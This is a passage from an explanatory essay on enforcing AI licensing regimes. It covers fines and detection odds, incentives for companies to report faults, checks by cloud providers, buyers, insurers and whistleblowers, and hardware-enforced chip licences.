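The threat of revocation deters only companies that already have a license. Stricter license conditions can even push companies out of the scheme, because they raise the cost of complying but not the expected cost of operating without a license.

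To deter the operator in the last row, the fine would have to exceed $50 million. A small company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so raising the fine to that level would add little deterrence. A fine based on sales is also a weak deterrent for smaller companies. At a 5% chance of detection, a fine of 3% of yearly sales outweighs a $500,000 compliance cost only for companies with yearly sales above about $333 million.

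If the regulator could order an unlicensed operator to stop and bar it from applying for a license for two years, the operator would risk losing two years of business as well as paying the fine. A company that can apply as soon as it is caught has much less reason to apply beforehand.

### Reporting bad news

A licensed company may still hide a serious fault. Suppose an honest report would lead the regulator to restrict its service for two months, costing the company $2 million. With the same figures as before, hiding the fault has an expected cost of $750,000, so the company would expect to save money by hiding it, even though it could lose its licence.

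The regulator could reduce what companies lose by being honest if it responded more mildly to faults they report themselves. In this example, the restriction would have to cost the company less than $750,000. A restriction that mild is reasonable for a fault the company can fix quickly, but not for one that endangers people in the meantime.

It could also raise the chance of detection, which would have to exceed about 13% for honest reporting to be in a company's interest. Independent records are the obvious way to do this, since another agency revealed what Cruise had left out. A health regulator could compare a company's incident reports with hospital complaints and insurance claims. If a device maker reported two injuries and insurers had paid for nine, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

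### Who else could check for a licence

Cloud providers could ask for a licence number before hosting a high-risk system. A dishonest customer could misdescribe its system, but investigators could later prove that it had lied. Guha and colleagues expect checks on cloud customers to become less effective as models need less computing power. These checks also would not cover a hospital that uses its own machines.

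*App stores* can refuse unlicensed apps, as China's do, but never see software that a company builds for its own staff.

Buyers are better placed to deal with renamed models. A hospital could refuse to pay for software unless the supplier gave it a licence number and named the underlying model. Each supplier would then have to ask its own suppliers for this information, so it would be passed on from product to product. This check would not cover a deployer that downloads a free model and adapts it, because there is no purchase.

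Insurers could refuse to cover harm from unlicensed AI. This would make breaking the rules more expensive without adding to the regulator's work, and insurers have a strong reason to investigate claims. But if a hospital used unlicensed AI, lost its cover and couldn't pay, an injured patient would go uncompensated. The law could require the insurer to pay the patient first, then let it recover the money from the hospital.

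Employees are the most promising source of information about unlicensed and internal use, because they can see systems that outsiders can't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. At those rates, a $5 million fine would produce a reward of $500,000 to $1.5 million. If rewards raised the chance of detecting an unlicensed operator from 5% to 15%, the expected cost of the fine alone would rise to $750,000, and applying for a licence would be cheaper. Rewards work less well where only one or two people know about the system, or where the staff don't know that it needs a licence.

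### Licences built into chips

Computer chips could enforce some licences themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *offline licensing*, in which a powerful AI chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. The licence could cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, and a secure clock or counter inside the chip would track how much was left. To renew the licence, the owner might have to show where the chip was and what it was for.

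Under this method, an operator that never applied for a licence would lose the use of its chips even if nobody was looking for it. The method is also fairly easy to target, because only a few companies make these chips. In 2023, high-end AI chips in data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

But the technology isn't ready. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on protecting the chips from tampering, possibly by governments, and on keeping their owners' data private. They also warn about cost and the time needed for large-scale production. Chips already in use would remain unlicensed unless their owners replaced them, and some companies have avoided restrictions by connecting large numbers of gaming chips. A government could abuse the power to switch off a company's computers, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

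Chip licences work best for large training runs, including those for models that a company never releases. They work poorly for high-risk uses that need little computing. A hospital can use a few ordinary chips to run a small program that ranks patients, and a chip that checks its own licence can't detect whether the program is ranking patients or sorting post.
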